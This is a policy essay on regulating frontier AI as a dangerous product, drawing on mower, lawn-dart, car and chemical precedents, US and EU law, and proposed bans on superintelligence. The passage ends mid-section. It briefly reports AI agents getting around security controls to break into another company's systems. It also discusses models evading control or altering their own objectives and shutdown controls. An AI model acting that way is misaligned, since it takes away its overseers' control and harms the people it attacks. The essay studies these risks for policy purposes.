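# Product-safety regulation for AI systems that could cause catastrophes

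## What product-safety law requires and what makes AI a hard case

Product-safety law sets rules for how safe goods must be when companies sell them, who may operate the more dangerous ones, and what must happen when one of them hurts somebody. Most of it developed around physical products with one or two obvious purposes, such as lawnmowers, cots and cars. Legislators have recently begun to extend it to artificial intelligence. The European Union modelled much of its AI Act on product-safety principles, and in September 2025 California enacted a law about catastrophes that might come from frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A legislator who wants to go further and treat such models as dangerous products can draw on many established rules and procedures. Some of them fit AI badly, and the problems are easier to see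 after looking at a product they fit well.

### Three layers of rules on a car

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets safety standards for new vehicles, and manufacturers must certify that their vehicles comply before selling them. The states test and license drivers, and they write and enforce traffic laws. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a guide for state legislatures, describes this division of responsibility and recommends keeping it largely unchanged for automated vehicles.

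Three kinds of rule apply to a car. Federal standards are design obligations, which are a maker's duties in how it builds, tests or secures a product. A driving licence gives a particular person permission to drive. Traffic law consists of use rules, which limit what people may do with a product once they have it.

Design obligations deal with dangers that no driver could see or fix, such as a brake hose that bursts under pressure, and they work in every car, whoever is driving. They don't address a teenager who has never learned to brake, whom licensing keeps off the road. Only traffic law forbids a licensed driver in a sound car from speeding past a school.

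The layers also depend on each other. Federal rules put seat belts in cars by 1968, but no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984, according to ABC 17 News.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, with benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion. These figures deserve some caution because NHTSA was evaluating its own work, but even if it overstated the benefits fivefold, they would still be more than three times the costs. Over nearly the same period, the death rate fell from 4.74 to 1.1 per 100 million vehicle miles, which NHTSA attributes to changed social norms and driving laws as well as safer vehicles. An estimated 39,345 people still died in US traffic crashes in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's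 *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). People can call this record a success because road deaths mostly happen a few at a time, and regulators can learn from each crash before the next one.

### Two legal tests of "safe enough"

Standards for particular goods never cover everything, so product law usually also has a catch-all rule. In the European Union this is the general safety requirement, Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023): "Economic operators shall place or make available on the market only safe products." An economic operator is a manufacturer, importer, distributor or similar business. A product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk, or only the minimum risks that go with its use and that are acceptable given a high level of protection for consumers. Risk combines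 the probability that a hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm.

Before selling a product, the maker must analyse its risks and write technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years and show to the authorities on request. If the product follows a published European standard, the authorities presume it safe for the risks that the standard covers, though they can still act on evidence of danger. A product is not legally dangerous merely because a safer one exists or could be built. Authorities must also take due account of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that they may act against a serious threat before the science is settled.

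The American test runs differently. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 set up a commission to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury". Its reach is broad, around 10,000 types of product, but the definition of a consumer product in the CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), the commission's own compilation of the statute, leaves out cars, pesticides, firearms, aircraft and drugs. Before it can issue a rule, under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the commission must make findings on the degree and nature of the risk, on the public's need for the product, and on what the rule would do to the product's usefulness, cost and availability. The benefits must bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and the rule must be the least burdensome one that does the job. (A ban needs the further finding that no feasible standard would protect the public.)

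How the balance works in practice is clearest from a case about lawnmowers, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980). The judges stated the test as a comparison, which amounts to this:

likelihood of injury × severity of injury > burden of the rule on makers and consumers

Mower blades were injuring about 77,000 Americans a year, at an economic cost of about $253 million excluding pain, or about $3,300 an injury. The commission wanted shields that would keep feet away from the blade, and expected them to prevent 13,000 foot injuries a year for about $4 a mower. If those injuries cost the average amount, the shields would save around $43 million a year, and the rule would pay for itself as long as Americans bought fewer than about 10.7 million mowers a year. This last calculation is based on the commission's figures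 and is not part of the judgment, but it is the kind of calculation the test involves.

The court struck down one part of the rule, a requirement that makers guard the chute that throws out the cut grass. The commission's evidence for it was a sample of 36 foot injuries, only one of which had happened at the chute. Two remarks in the court's reasoning matter a great deal for AI, one favoring regulation and the other limiting it. The judges accepted that even a very remote chance of an extremely severe injury could be unreasonable, if a rule would reduce it effectively without making the product much more expensive or less useful. But they also held, quoting an earlier case, that the risk must be "a real, and not a speculative, risk", and that the commission bears the burden of showing it.

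A disaster that has never happened provides no cases to study, so a regulator would have to argue from laboratory tests and from reasoning about what a model could do. It is unclear how far judges would accept such arguments. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit did let the commission test the strength of the shields without counting injuries from weak ones, since a shield that snaps off is obviously useless. But it did so only because the industry conceded the underlying danger to feet. The commission could therefore use reasoning to settle the details of a remedy, but it still needed evidence that the hazard existed.

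### Before the harm and after it

Lawyers use *ex ante* for rules that bind a company before anyone is hurt, such as the European risk analysis, and *ex post* for remedies that follow an injury, such as a lawsuit for damages. Recalls fall in between, since a regulator orders them after sale, and often after an injury, to prevent future injuries.

In the American consumer system, the Consumer Product Safety Commission protects the public mainly after products go on sale, and it usually has to defer to voluntary standards that industry writes, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains. In the 46 years to 2018, it issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the Act. Digital technology has had even less regulation in advance. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that since the 1990s legislators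 have generally held online services liable only once a breach of law occurs. It names nuclear technology and human cloning as the rare fields that societies restricted in advance.

Their paper, which analyses a draft of the EU's AI Act, argues against adding AI to that group. Product-safety regulation starts from a harm and works backward to the measures that would prevent it, and they think AI is so versatile that it has too many possible harms for this method to work. They would rather hold firms liable after harm occurs, which gives each firm a reason to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it. This has some merit for ordinary harms, because a regulator who waits does not have to guess what will go wrong. But liability requires a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay, and for the worst harms considered here, one or both may be missing.

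### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic harm, as frontier AI laws have begun to define it, ranges from dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage from one cause to human extinction. California's law, SB 53, has the most precise wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the text, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property losses. (The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it.) An event could therefore qualify without killing anyone.

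The harm must also arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

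The single-incident condition excludes some large harms. If a model helped ten unconnected poisoners kill ten people each, a hundred people would be dead, but on the plain words of the statute no catastrophe would have occurred. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which might have included a string of linked attacks. However, that draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, a figure that also appears in an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final threshold is a political choice and doesn't correspond to any natural boundary. The statute also has no higher tier, so 51 serious injuries and the end of civilisation fall into the same legal category.

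### Four differences between a frontier model and a toaster

A toaster's maker can list its foreseeable uses and misuses on a page and test for them. A frontier model has countless uses by design, and SB 53's definition requires that it be "designed for generality of output". This makes the European test hard to apply, because it depends on reasonably foreseeable use. If every imaginable use counts as foreseeable, perhaps no capable model is safe, but if only common uses count, the assessment leaves out the rare use that kills thousands. Kretschmer and colleagues' objection is strongest here, although they were writing about a law that covers discrimination, privacy and disinformation as well as physical safety. A statute about three or four named catastrophes has far fewer harms to work back from.

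AI also differs from a mower in whom it harms. A mower mostly injures its user, who has every reason to pay a little more for a shield. Someone who dies in an engineered epidemic never bought or used the model that helped to make it, and the customer who did use it may have wanted an epidemic. Market pressure for safety is therefore weak, and the law also has a gap in protecting bystanders. The European Union defines a safe product in terms of the health and safety of consumers, which, read literally, leaves bystanders out. The American Act aims to protect "the public", so it covers them more easily. Cars kill bystanders as well, but driver licensing and traffic laws make up for much of the gap.

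AI models are also much easier to copy than physical products. Factories make products one at a time, and regulators routinely rely on being able to count them. For example, NHTSA can let a carmaker sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet federal standards, and the cap limits the damage if the exemption proves a mistake. A trained model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, and every copy has the same flaws. A recall, which European law defines as an effort to get a product back from consumers, achieves little once strangers have the file. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, a single repair reaches every user, much as some carmakers now fix recalled vehicles with over-the-air software updates. Developers lose this advantage with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run.

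The last difference is that the worst harm may be irreversible. Regulators have written product-safety rules mostly in response to injuries. The mower standard was based on 77,000 injuries a year, and Congress created NHTSA in 1970, when more than 52,000 people died on American roads. Nobody can use past injuries to set a standard for an extinction-level accident. Even an accident well short of extinction could do more harm than decades of ordinary product failures, so improving the rules only after each failure would be too late. The precautionary clause in European law gives regulators room to act earlier, while American law gives them much less because it requires a risk to be real and not speculative.

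### A product that is also a driver

Self-driving cars have already raised another difficulty, which the comparison with a toaster misses. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 proposal, London and Danks of Carnegie Mellon University observed that a self-driving car has to qualify both as a vehicle and as a driver, and that the two tests have little in common. Vehicle standards measure performance in a known setting, such as how well the brakes work. A driving test checks that a person knows the rules and can complete a short course. The course can be short because examiners assume that a human who passes will cope with roads the test didn't include, but they can't assume this of software.

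London and Danks used cruise control as an example. A regulator can measure how well the device holds a speed, but the driver decides whether the road is suitable for using it. A self-driving car makes that judgment itself. Regulators must define a setting before they can write a performance standard, but a standard for self-driving cars would have to test whether the car recognises the setting it is in. London and Danks doubted that such a standard was possible.

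Eight years later, the rules still only partly fit driverless vehicles. The Congressional Research Service reports that many federal standards still assume a human driver with pedals and a steering wheel, and that most driverless vehicles keep those controls in order to comply. Researchers and manufacturers have not agreed on how to measure the safety of these vehicles. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's question-and-answer page, *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, lists who licenses the automation as "undetermined currently".

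Traffic law also had a gap. In California, driverless cars that broke traffic rules went unpenalized until new regulations took effect on 1 July 2026, as the Miami Herald (2026) reported. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026), the company must forward the notice to the state within 72 hours, or in some cases 24, or risk its permit. The DMV then investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company cannot fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). Because these cars have no human driver, one company now has the duties that used to be split between a manufacturer and a driver.

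A general AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, raises the same question. It is a product, and a regulator can ask whether its developer tested it properly and secured it against theft. It also does things that the law has always expected a responsible person to do, such as deciding whether an instruction is legitimate or when to stop and ask. California's legislators partly recognised this when they wrote of conduct that would be murder or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Yet there is no equivalent of the driving test for such an agent, and the rules for the situations it faces are less clear than the rules of the road.

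London and Danks imagine a delivery truck that runs only between an airport and a few depots, and then the same truck, with the same software, sent to any address in a city. For safety purposes, they treat these as two different systems and would evaluate the truck again before the change. By the same reasoning, approval of a model as a chat assistant would not extend to that model once someone connects it to a company's bank account or a laboratory's ordering system.

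## Deciding whether a dangerous product may be sold at all

Product law forbids the sale of unsafe goods, but legislators judge goods together with the rules on their sale and use. This is why cars, explosives and pesticides can be sold legally even though they kill people every year. A pesticide may be too poisonous to sell freely, but the public may accept the remaining danger if a regulator controls the label, the dose and, in some cases, who may spray it. Bans are for goods that no such controls can make acceptable, so anyone who wants to ban a class of AI system under this kind of law has to show both that it is dangerous and that lesser measures would fail.

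### When American law allows a ban

Section 8 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission ban a product only if it finds both that the product poses an unreasonable risk and that "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public. To show that no standard would work, the commission must rule out remedies that industry may never have tried. It must also make the usual findings for a safety rule. For example, if companies have adopted a voluntary standard, the commission must find either that following it would not reduce the risk enough or that too few companies will follow it (federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile). Under a similar law for AI, developers could point to their safety frameworks, the written plans under which they test models for dangerous capabilities, as voluntary standards.

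The U.S. Congress' *Federal Hazardous Substances Act* (1960) sets an older test for household chemicals. It lets the commission ban a chemical if only keeping it off the market would adequately protect the public, whatever warnings its label carries. Under this test the alternative to a ban is a label, while section 8 requires the commission to consider any feasible standard.

Congress was stricter about toys. It banned any toy that contains a hazardous substance, but told the commission to exempt articles such as chemistry sets, which need the substance to work, if they carry adequate warnings and are meant for children old enough to heed them. Like a chemistry set, a capable AI model may need hazardous content to be useful. Knowledge of how viruses spread helps both a vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist, and a developer can't easily remove it for only one of them. But the exemption relies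 on warnings, which work only when the user wants to avoid the harm.

If the commission finds that household sale of a substance is an imminent hazard to public health, it can ban the substance by a published order while it completes the rulemaking.

The commission has also acted on incomplete evidence when the product hardly mattered. In the 1970s it banned artificial ash, used to decorate gas fires, that contained breathable asbestos. The commission acknowledged in its findings that nobody had measured how much asbestos the ash released into the air in homes (reprinted in its collected rules, Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2016). It reasoned that draughts would stir up the asbestos, that manufacturers already had four substitutes, and that the ban would cost consumers less than $25,000 in total. Scientists already knew that asbestos causes cancer, so the commission was guessing only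 about exposure. Even so, it needed much less proof than it would have needed to ban a product that people relied on.

### Lawn darts, from warning labels to a ban

A lawn dart is a weighted dart about a foot long, with a metal shaft, that players throw at a target on the grass. The Food and Drug Administration proposed an outright ban in 1970 but relented after a petition, as Commissioner Anne Graham recounted in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Votes Lawn Dart Ban* (1988). Companies could still sell the darts to adults as a game of skill, with warning labels, but not in toy shops or toy departments.

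This compromise lasted 18 years and did not work. Many manufacturers left off the label, and a third of the retailers in one survey stocked the darts alongside children's games, according to The Hustle's *Why it's (thankfully) hard to buy lawn darts*. Emergency rooms treated about 6,100 lawn-dart injuries between 1978 and 1986, four-fifths of them in children under 15. In October 1987 the commission announced that it might tighten the labelling and marketing rules or ban the darts. It voted 2–1 for a ban the following May. Congress passed its own ban before the commission's final vote, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Votes Final Ban On Lawn Darts* (1988), and the commission's rule took effect on 19 December 1988.

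The findings follow the statute closely. The commission counted about 670 injuries a year, roughly 25 of which required a hospital stay, and found that at least three children had died since 1970. The dart's weight, speed and narrow shaft could drive it through a child's skull, and the tip did not look sharp enough to warn a parent. The public needed lawn darts only for recreation, which other games could supply. Labels and marketing limits would not keep the darts away from children. In the 25 injury reports that identified the players, the players were children. The commission also concluded that a performance standard separating dangerous darts from harmless ones wasn't feasible.

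Lawn darts did little harm by the standards of product regulation. They injured fewer than one person for every hundred injured by mower blades, and killed about one child every six years. The commission banned lawn darts but only regulated mowers, because mowers are useful and a shield makes them safer, while lawn darts can't be blunted and still stick in the lawn. The decision depended less on the size of the harm than on whether anyone could reduce it and what people would lose without the product.

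In May, Commissioner Carol Dawson voted against banning lawn darts. She wrote that she would never buy them herself but was "not prepared to make that absolute choice for every other American", and she thought the commission had not yet tried every alternative. She had a point about enforcement, since retailers had been ignoring the existing rules. However, the commission's technical staff had concluded that selling the darts only to adults would not stop children from playing with them.

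The ban did not remove the darts that companies had already sold. Two years after the ban, *Childhood lawn dart injuries* (1990) reported that 10 to 15 million sets were still in American homes, or about ten years of sales at the rate the commission had estimated. A sales ban on an open-weight model would leave the same problem, and people could also make more copies of the model.

### A frontier model under the same test

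If a legislature copied section 8 into an AI statute, a regulator that wanted to ban a frontier model would first have to show that the developer was distributing it or was about to. That would be easy for a chat assistant with paying customers. But the ban would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only in its own laboratory, because the developer would not be distributing it.

Next comes unreasonable risk, where the regulator has to compare the danger with everything the ban would take away. The comparison that the judges used for mowers needs one more term here, because other companies may offer much the same model:

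yearly chance of catastrophe × harm × share of the risk that the ban removes > yearly benefits lost

A hypothetical example shows how much the decision depends on the unknowns. Suppose that banning a model would cost its users $50 billion a year in lost benefits, and that each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a round figure close to those American agencies use. The table gives the yearly chance of catastrophe above which the ban would be worthwhile.

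| Deaths in the catastrophe | Ban removes all of the risk | Ban removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 such events a year | 1,000 such events a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 160,000 |

A disaster just large enough to count as catastrophic under California's law could not justify this ban. Even without valuing future generations, a risk of extinction could justify it at a probability too low for any laboratory test to confirm or rule out. For a disaster that kills a million people, the answer depends on whether the yearly chance is closer to 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000, which nobody knows.

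In 2026 hundreds of AI agents got around security controls and broke into another company's systems, as a lawyer described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White) reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the break-in, which was at the AI company Hugging Face. A regulator could therefore prove that agents sometimes escape their limits, but it would lack evidence for the steps between a break-in and mass death. Expert opinion doesn't supply that evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. But the survey result concerns AI in general, and a section 8 case would concern one model.

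The mower judgment's allowance for remote but extreme dangers is little help in justifying a ban, because it covered only rules that leave the product about as cheap and useful as before, and a ban takes the product off the market.

The regulator would then have to show that no feasible standard could protect the public. Its chances of showing this depend on the danger. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious ones and closing accounts. These measures are imperfect, but the statute requires only adequate protection. Loss of control is different, because no one has a reliable test of whether a model more capable than its examiners will stay within its instructions. The lack of a workable performance test counted in favor of banning lawn darts, and a regulator could make the same argument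 about such a model. But if no test can show that a model is safe, then probably no test has shown that it is dangerous, and the regulator would already have needed that evidence to prove unreasonable risk.

On current evidence, a regulator would probably lose a section 8 case against frontier models as a class. It would have a better chance against a narrower target, such as the open-weight release of a model shown to guide novices through making a pathogen. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and if the release were banned, people with legitimate uses could still access the model through the developer's service.

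When the regulator must prove that a product is dangerous, missing evidence favors the seller. If the danger turns out to be real, the people harmed are mostly bystanders. If developers had to prove safety instead, missing evidence would hurt the patients, workers and firms who would have gained from a model that was in fact harmless. Both groups are hard to identify in advance, while the developer is easy to identify and can afford lawyers.

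Slow proceedings also benefit the seller. The lawn-dart proceeding took 14 months from first notice to ban, and the commission's chairman called that expeditious. A developer could replace its model with a more capable one before such a proceeding ended.

### Courts that judged whole categories of product

American judges have sometimes faced a similar question in lawsuits. In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983), a man dived into a shallow above-ground swimming pool and struck his head when his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, even if nobody knew a better way to line it, which comes close to letting a jury decide that a product should not be sold.

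New Jersey's legislature narrowed the rule in 1987. A maker can now usually defend itself by showing that no practical safer design was available. The defence fails only if the judge finds, by clear and convincing evidence, that the product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous, that it has little or no usefulness, and that it either endangers people other than its user or carries risks its user could not be expected to know. A frontier model might well endanger bystanders, but no judge could find that it has little or no usefulness.

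The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law many judges follow, kept a similar exception in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). An injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, but not if the product has a "manifestly unreasonable design", meaning that it is very dangerous and has little social value. The example given is a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A gun that fires soft pellets is a safer alternative if the category is toy guns in general. But if buyers want the realism of hard pellets and the court treats only hard-pellet guns as comparable, no safer alternative exists and the court has to judge the whole category.

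The same choice arises with AI, and how the product category is defined largely decides the case. A specialised medical program counts as a safer alternative to an all-purpose agent if the category is "software that helps doctors", but not if it is "a system that can do any job a person can".

*Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985) arose after a robber shot a grocery worker with a cheap, short-barrelled revolver. Maryland's highest court found nothing wrong with the gun's design, since it had fired as intended, but it made the makers and sellers of "Saturday Night Specials" (small, cheap and inaccurate handguns) liable for injuries that criminals caused with them. The court reasoned that the sellers knew or should have known that such guns were chiefly useful for crime. The definition was so loose that a manufacturer could not be sure which of its guns a jury would put in the category.

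In 1988 the legislature abolished this liability and created a Handgun Roster Board, which lists the handguns that dealers may sell. The board considers concealability, accuracy, quality and usefulness for sport, self-defence or police work, among other things. A manufacturer now needs the board to list its gun before the first sale, whereas under *Kelley* it faced liability only after a shooting. Approval before sale suits AI better, because a court that waits for an injured plaintiff can do little about a catastrophe. A board could also keep its list current more easily, since there are far fewer frontier models than handguns.

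### Prohibition until someone proves safety

Some campaigners and legislators want to put the burden of proof on developers before development begins. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. The statement is short and does not specify who would certify the consensus or what would count as public support.

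Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, gives a fuller argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot reliably predict what the systems will do. Aguirre thinks this becomes unmanageable when a system combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, because people would be trying to control something they do not understand and cannot keep up with. He would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and require extensive safety guarantees before anyone develops the most dangerous systems. Society would get the benefits of AI from "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks at least one of the three properties.

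Tool AI could limit what people lose from a ban, as other garden games did in the lawn-dart findings. This depends on whether it can do the same work as the banned systems. Reading scans or predicting protein shapes requires no autonomy, but companies also want agents that finish long projects without supervision, and that work does require it. Aguirre's claim that such systems are "inherently uncontrollable" rests on our ignorance of how they work, which later research could reduce. He would let humanity build more powerful systems once it has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely.

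Druzin and colleagues argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, binding where delay may have irreversible consequences. They apply it to human extinction, whose probability scientists dispute but generally agree is above zero. They also cite the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them.

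Even if every step of the argument holds, it establishes only a duty to regulate, which a state could meet with licences or testing instead of a ban. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is still disputed, which makes it a weak basis for forcing an unwilling government to act.

Sanders and Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process ready. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass.

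Representative Ro Khanna's plan targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported that Khanna's bill would ban models that improve themselves in this way, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency allows them.

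American product law already contains a provisional ban of this sort. In 2008 Congress banned three phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, at concentrations above 0.1 percent in any toy that a child could put in its mouth. Under the U.S. Code, the ban was to last until a panel of scientists had studied the chemicals and the Consumer Product Safety Commission had issued a final rule. Congress gave the panel 18 months, but the commission did not finish until 2017, when it kept the ban on one of the chemicals and lifted it on the other two. So a provisional ban can be lifted, though perhaps years late.

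The findings in section 8 bind only the commission, so Congress did not need to make them. A legislature can pass a statute that requires sellers to prove their products are safe. Toymakers, however, had other ways to soften plastic in the meantime.

### California's pause on self-improving AI

California's legislature took up the same idea on 7 December 2026, the first day of its new session. A bill from Senator Jerry McNerney would temporarily halt the development of recursive self-improvement, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Two other bills stop short of a general moratorium. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would let the governor's emergency office limit the computing power that developers use for frontier research, and delay the internal use of models that automate such research. Assemblymember Rebecca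 Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would let the office order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. This power resembles the power to ban an imminently hazardous chemical before completing the rulemaking, but the office could use it before anyone sells the model.

Supporters think they have little time. Thomas Woodside's organisation, the Secure AI Project, sponsors the Becker and Bauer-Kahan bills. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he is very uncertain. But federal law may override all three bills. Newsweek describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

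### Lost benefits and rivals who do not stop

A ban on superintelligence would remove no product now on sale, so its harm would come from preventing discoveries. The Future of Life Institute itself acknowledges that innovative AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". If a ban delayed the cure for a disease by ten years, people would die because of the delay, and those deaths would be irreversible too. Precaution can therefore be an argument against a ban as well as for one. The usual reply is that a civilisation can resume research after a delay but can't recover from extinction. That is a good reply, but it is a much stronger argument for a pause than for the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

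Foreign competition is a more practical difficulty. When American shops stopped selling lawn darts, American children became safer regardless of what shops abroad sold. But a model trained abroad can help someone release a pathogen that spreads across borders, and if only one country bans such a model, the ban may mainly change who builds it. The table above covers both cases, with one ban that removes all of the risk and another that removes a tenth.

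Supporters of a ban also propose international measures. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, and Khanna's bill has similar provisions aimed at China and other adversaries. Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could enforce caps through the supply chain. That is a stronger means of enforcement than any regulator had over lawn darts, but it works only while chipmaking stays concentrated and the countries that host it cooperate.

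A national ban has some value even without a treaty. If the leading developers are all in one country, stopping them also slows everyone who learns from their work. A government that has restrained its own companies can also more credibly ask others to do the same. The benefit shrinks as foreign developers catch up, so a government that wants a treaty has reason to seek one while its companies still lead.

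### Saying what the ban covers

The commission defined lawn darts in two sentences, with a note excluding horseshoes and indoor darts. The AI systems covered by the proposals are harder to define.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Statement from the Future of Life Institute | Developing AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
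| Bill from Sanders and Casar | Developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Nothing, since the ban is permanent |
| Khanna's planned bill, as Stan reports it | Models that recursively improve themselves or alter their own objectives or controls | Federal safeguards and an agency's permission |
| Aguirre | Training or running AI above a cap on computing power | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern |

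The statement describes AI with abilities well beyond any human's. Sanders and Casar's summary covers AI that only matches people across "a broad range" of tasks, and even AI that someone could "easily" modify to do so. Fortune reports the definition as AI that exceeds human ability and doesn't mention matching it. Because of that difference, a court might have to decide whether the definition covers models already on the market. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that on the day Sanders announced the idea, OpenAI released a model that its president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

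Self-improvement is no easier to define. Companies already use AI to help train new AI, so a ban has to distinguish AI that assists programmers from AI that runs the research itself, and there may be no sharp line between them. Becker's bill avoids some of this difficulty by regulating amounts of computing power. Developers would report each month how they divide their computing power among research, risk mitigation and customers, and the state could then limit the research share.

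Congress did much the same with phthalates when it wrote a percentage into the statute instead of banning "unsafe plastic". An inspector can check a number, but the number is only a proxy for the danger, so a ban may stop harmless projects and miss an efficient dangerous one. Sanders proposed an even cruder proxy in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safety legislation. Data centers are easy to recognise, but many of them have nothing to do with frontier AI.

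### The European list of prohibited practices

The European Union has outlawed some AI since February 2025, and it avoided the problem of measuring intelligence by listing practices. Article 5 of the AI Act originally had eight entries. Companies and authorities may not use AI for:

- manipulation that causes significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm
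- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting crime from a person's profile alone
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions

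An amending regulation of July 2026 added two more entries, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

None of the ten entries in Article 5 refers to a level of capability, so a company could sell a model able to help design a pandemic without breaching that article, though it would have other duties under the Act. The list also applies only to the European market. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, criticises the fact that companies can still export systems they may not sell at home. This leaves foreign victims of nudification apps unprotected, and if the list covered models that could cause a catastrophe, the same gap would leave Europeans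 unprotected too.

The new entries are still a useful precedent because of how they treat general-purpose systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they cover systems designed to make the forbidden material and systems whose lack of reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. The legality of an ordinary image generator therefore depends on its safeguards.

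A legislator could apply the same wording to catastrophic harm and prohibit any model from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain working help with a mass-casualty weapon, unless effective safeguards prevent it. The law would not have to define superintelligence, and it would give developers a strong reason to build the safeguards and keep evidence that they work. It would suit misuse better than loss of control, where there may be no forbidden output to name in advance. The AI Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, so a rule with the same exemption would apply too late to stop a model from escaping during development.

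## Deciding which AI systems are covered and when the duties begin

Any rule on AI, whether a ban or a duty to test, has to specify whether it covers uses, finished systems, models or companies, and all four are often present at once. Suppose a developer trains a general model. A software firm connects it to a search tool and an ordering account and sells the result as a laboratory assistant, and a drug company uses the assistant to order DNA. A rule on uses binds the drug company when it orders DNA with AI. A rule on finished systems binds the software firm. A rule on models binds the developer for that one model, while a rule on companies binds the developer for everything it does, including work it never sells.

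The choice of target also affects when duties can begin. A rule on companies can apply before training begins, while a rule on uses cannot apply until a customer has the product.

### Rules on uses and finished systems

Regulating AI by its use seems the least burdensome option, because most uses of a general model are harmless. The EU AI Act does this with its high-risk category, which places heavier duties on AI intended for purposes such as hiring, education and policing.

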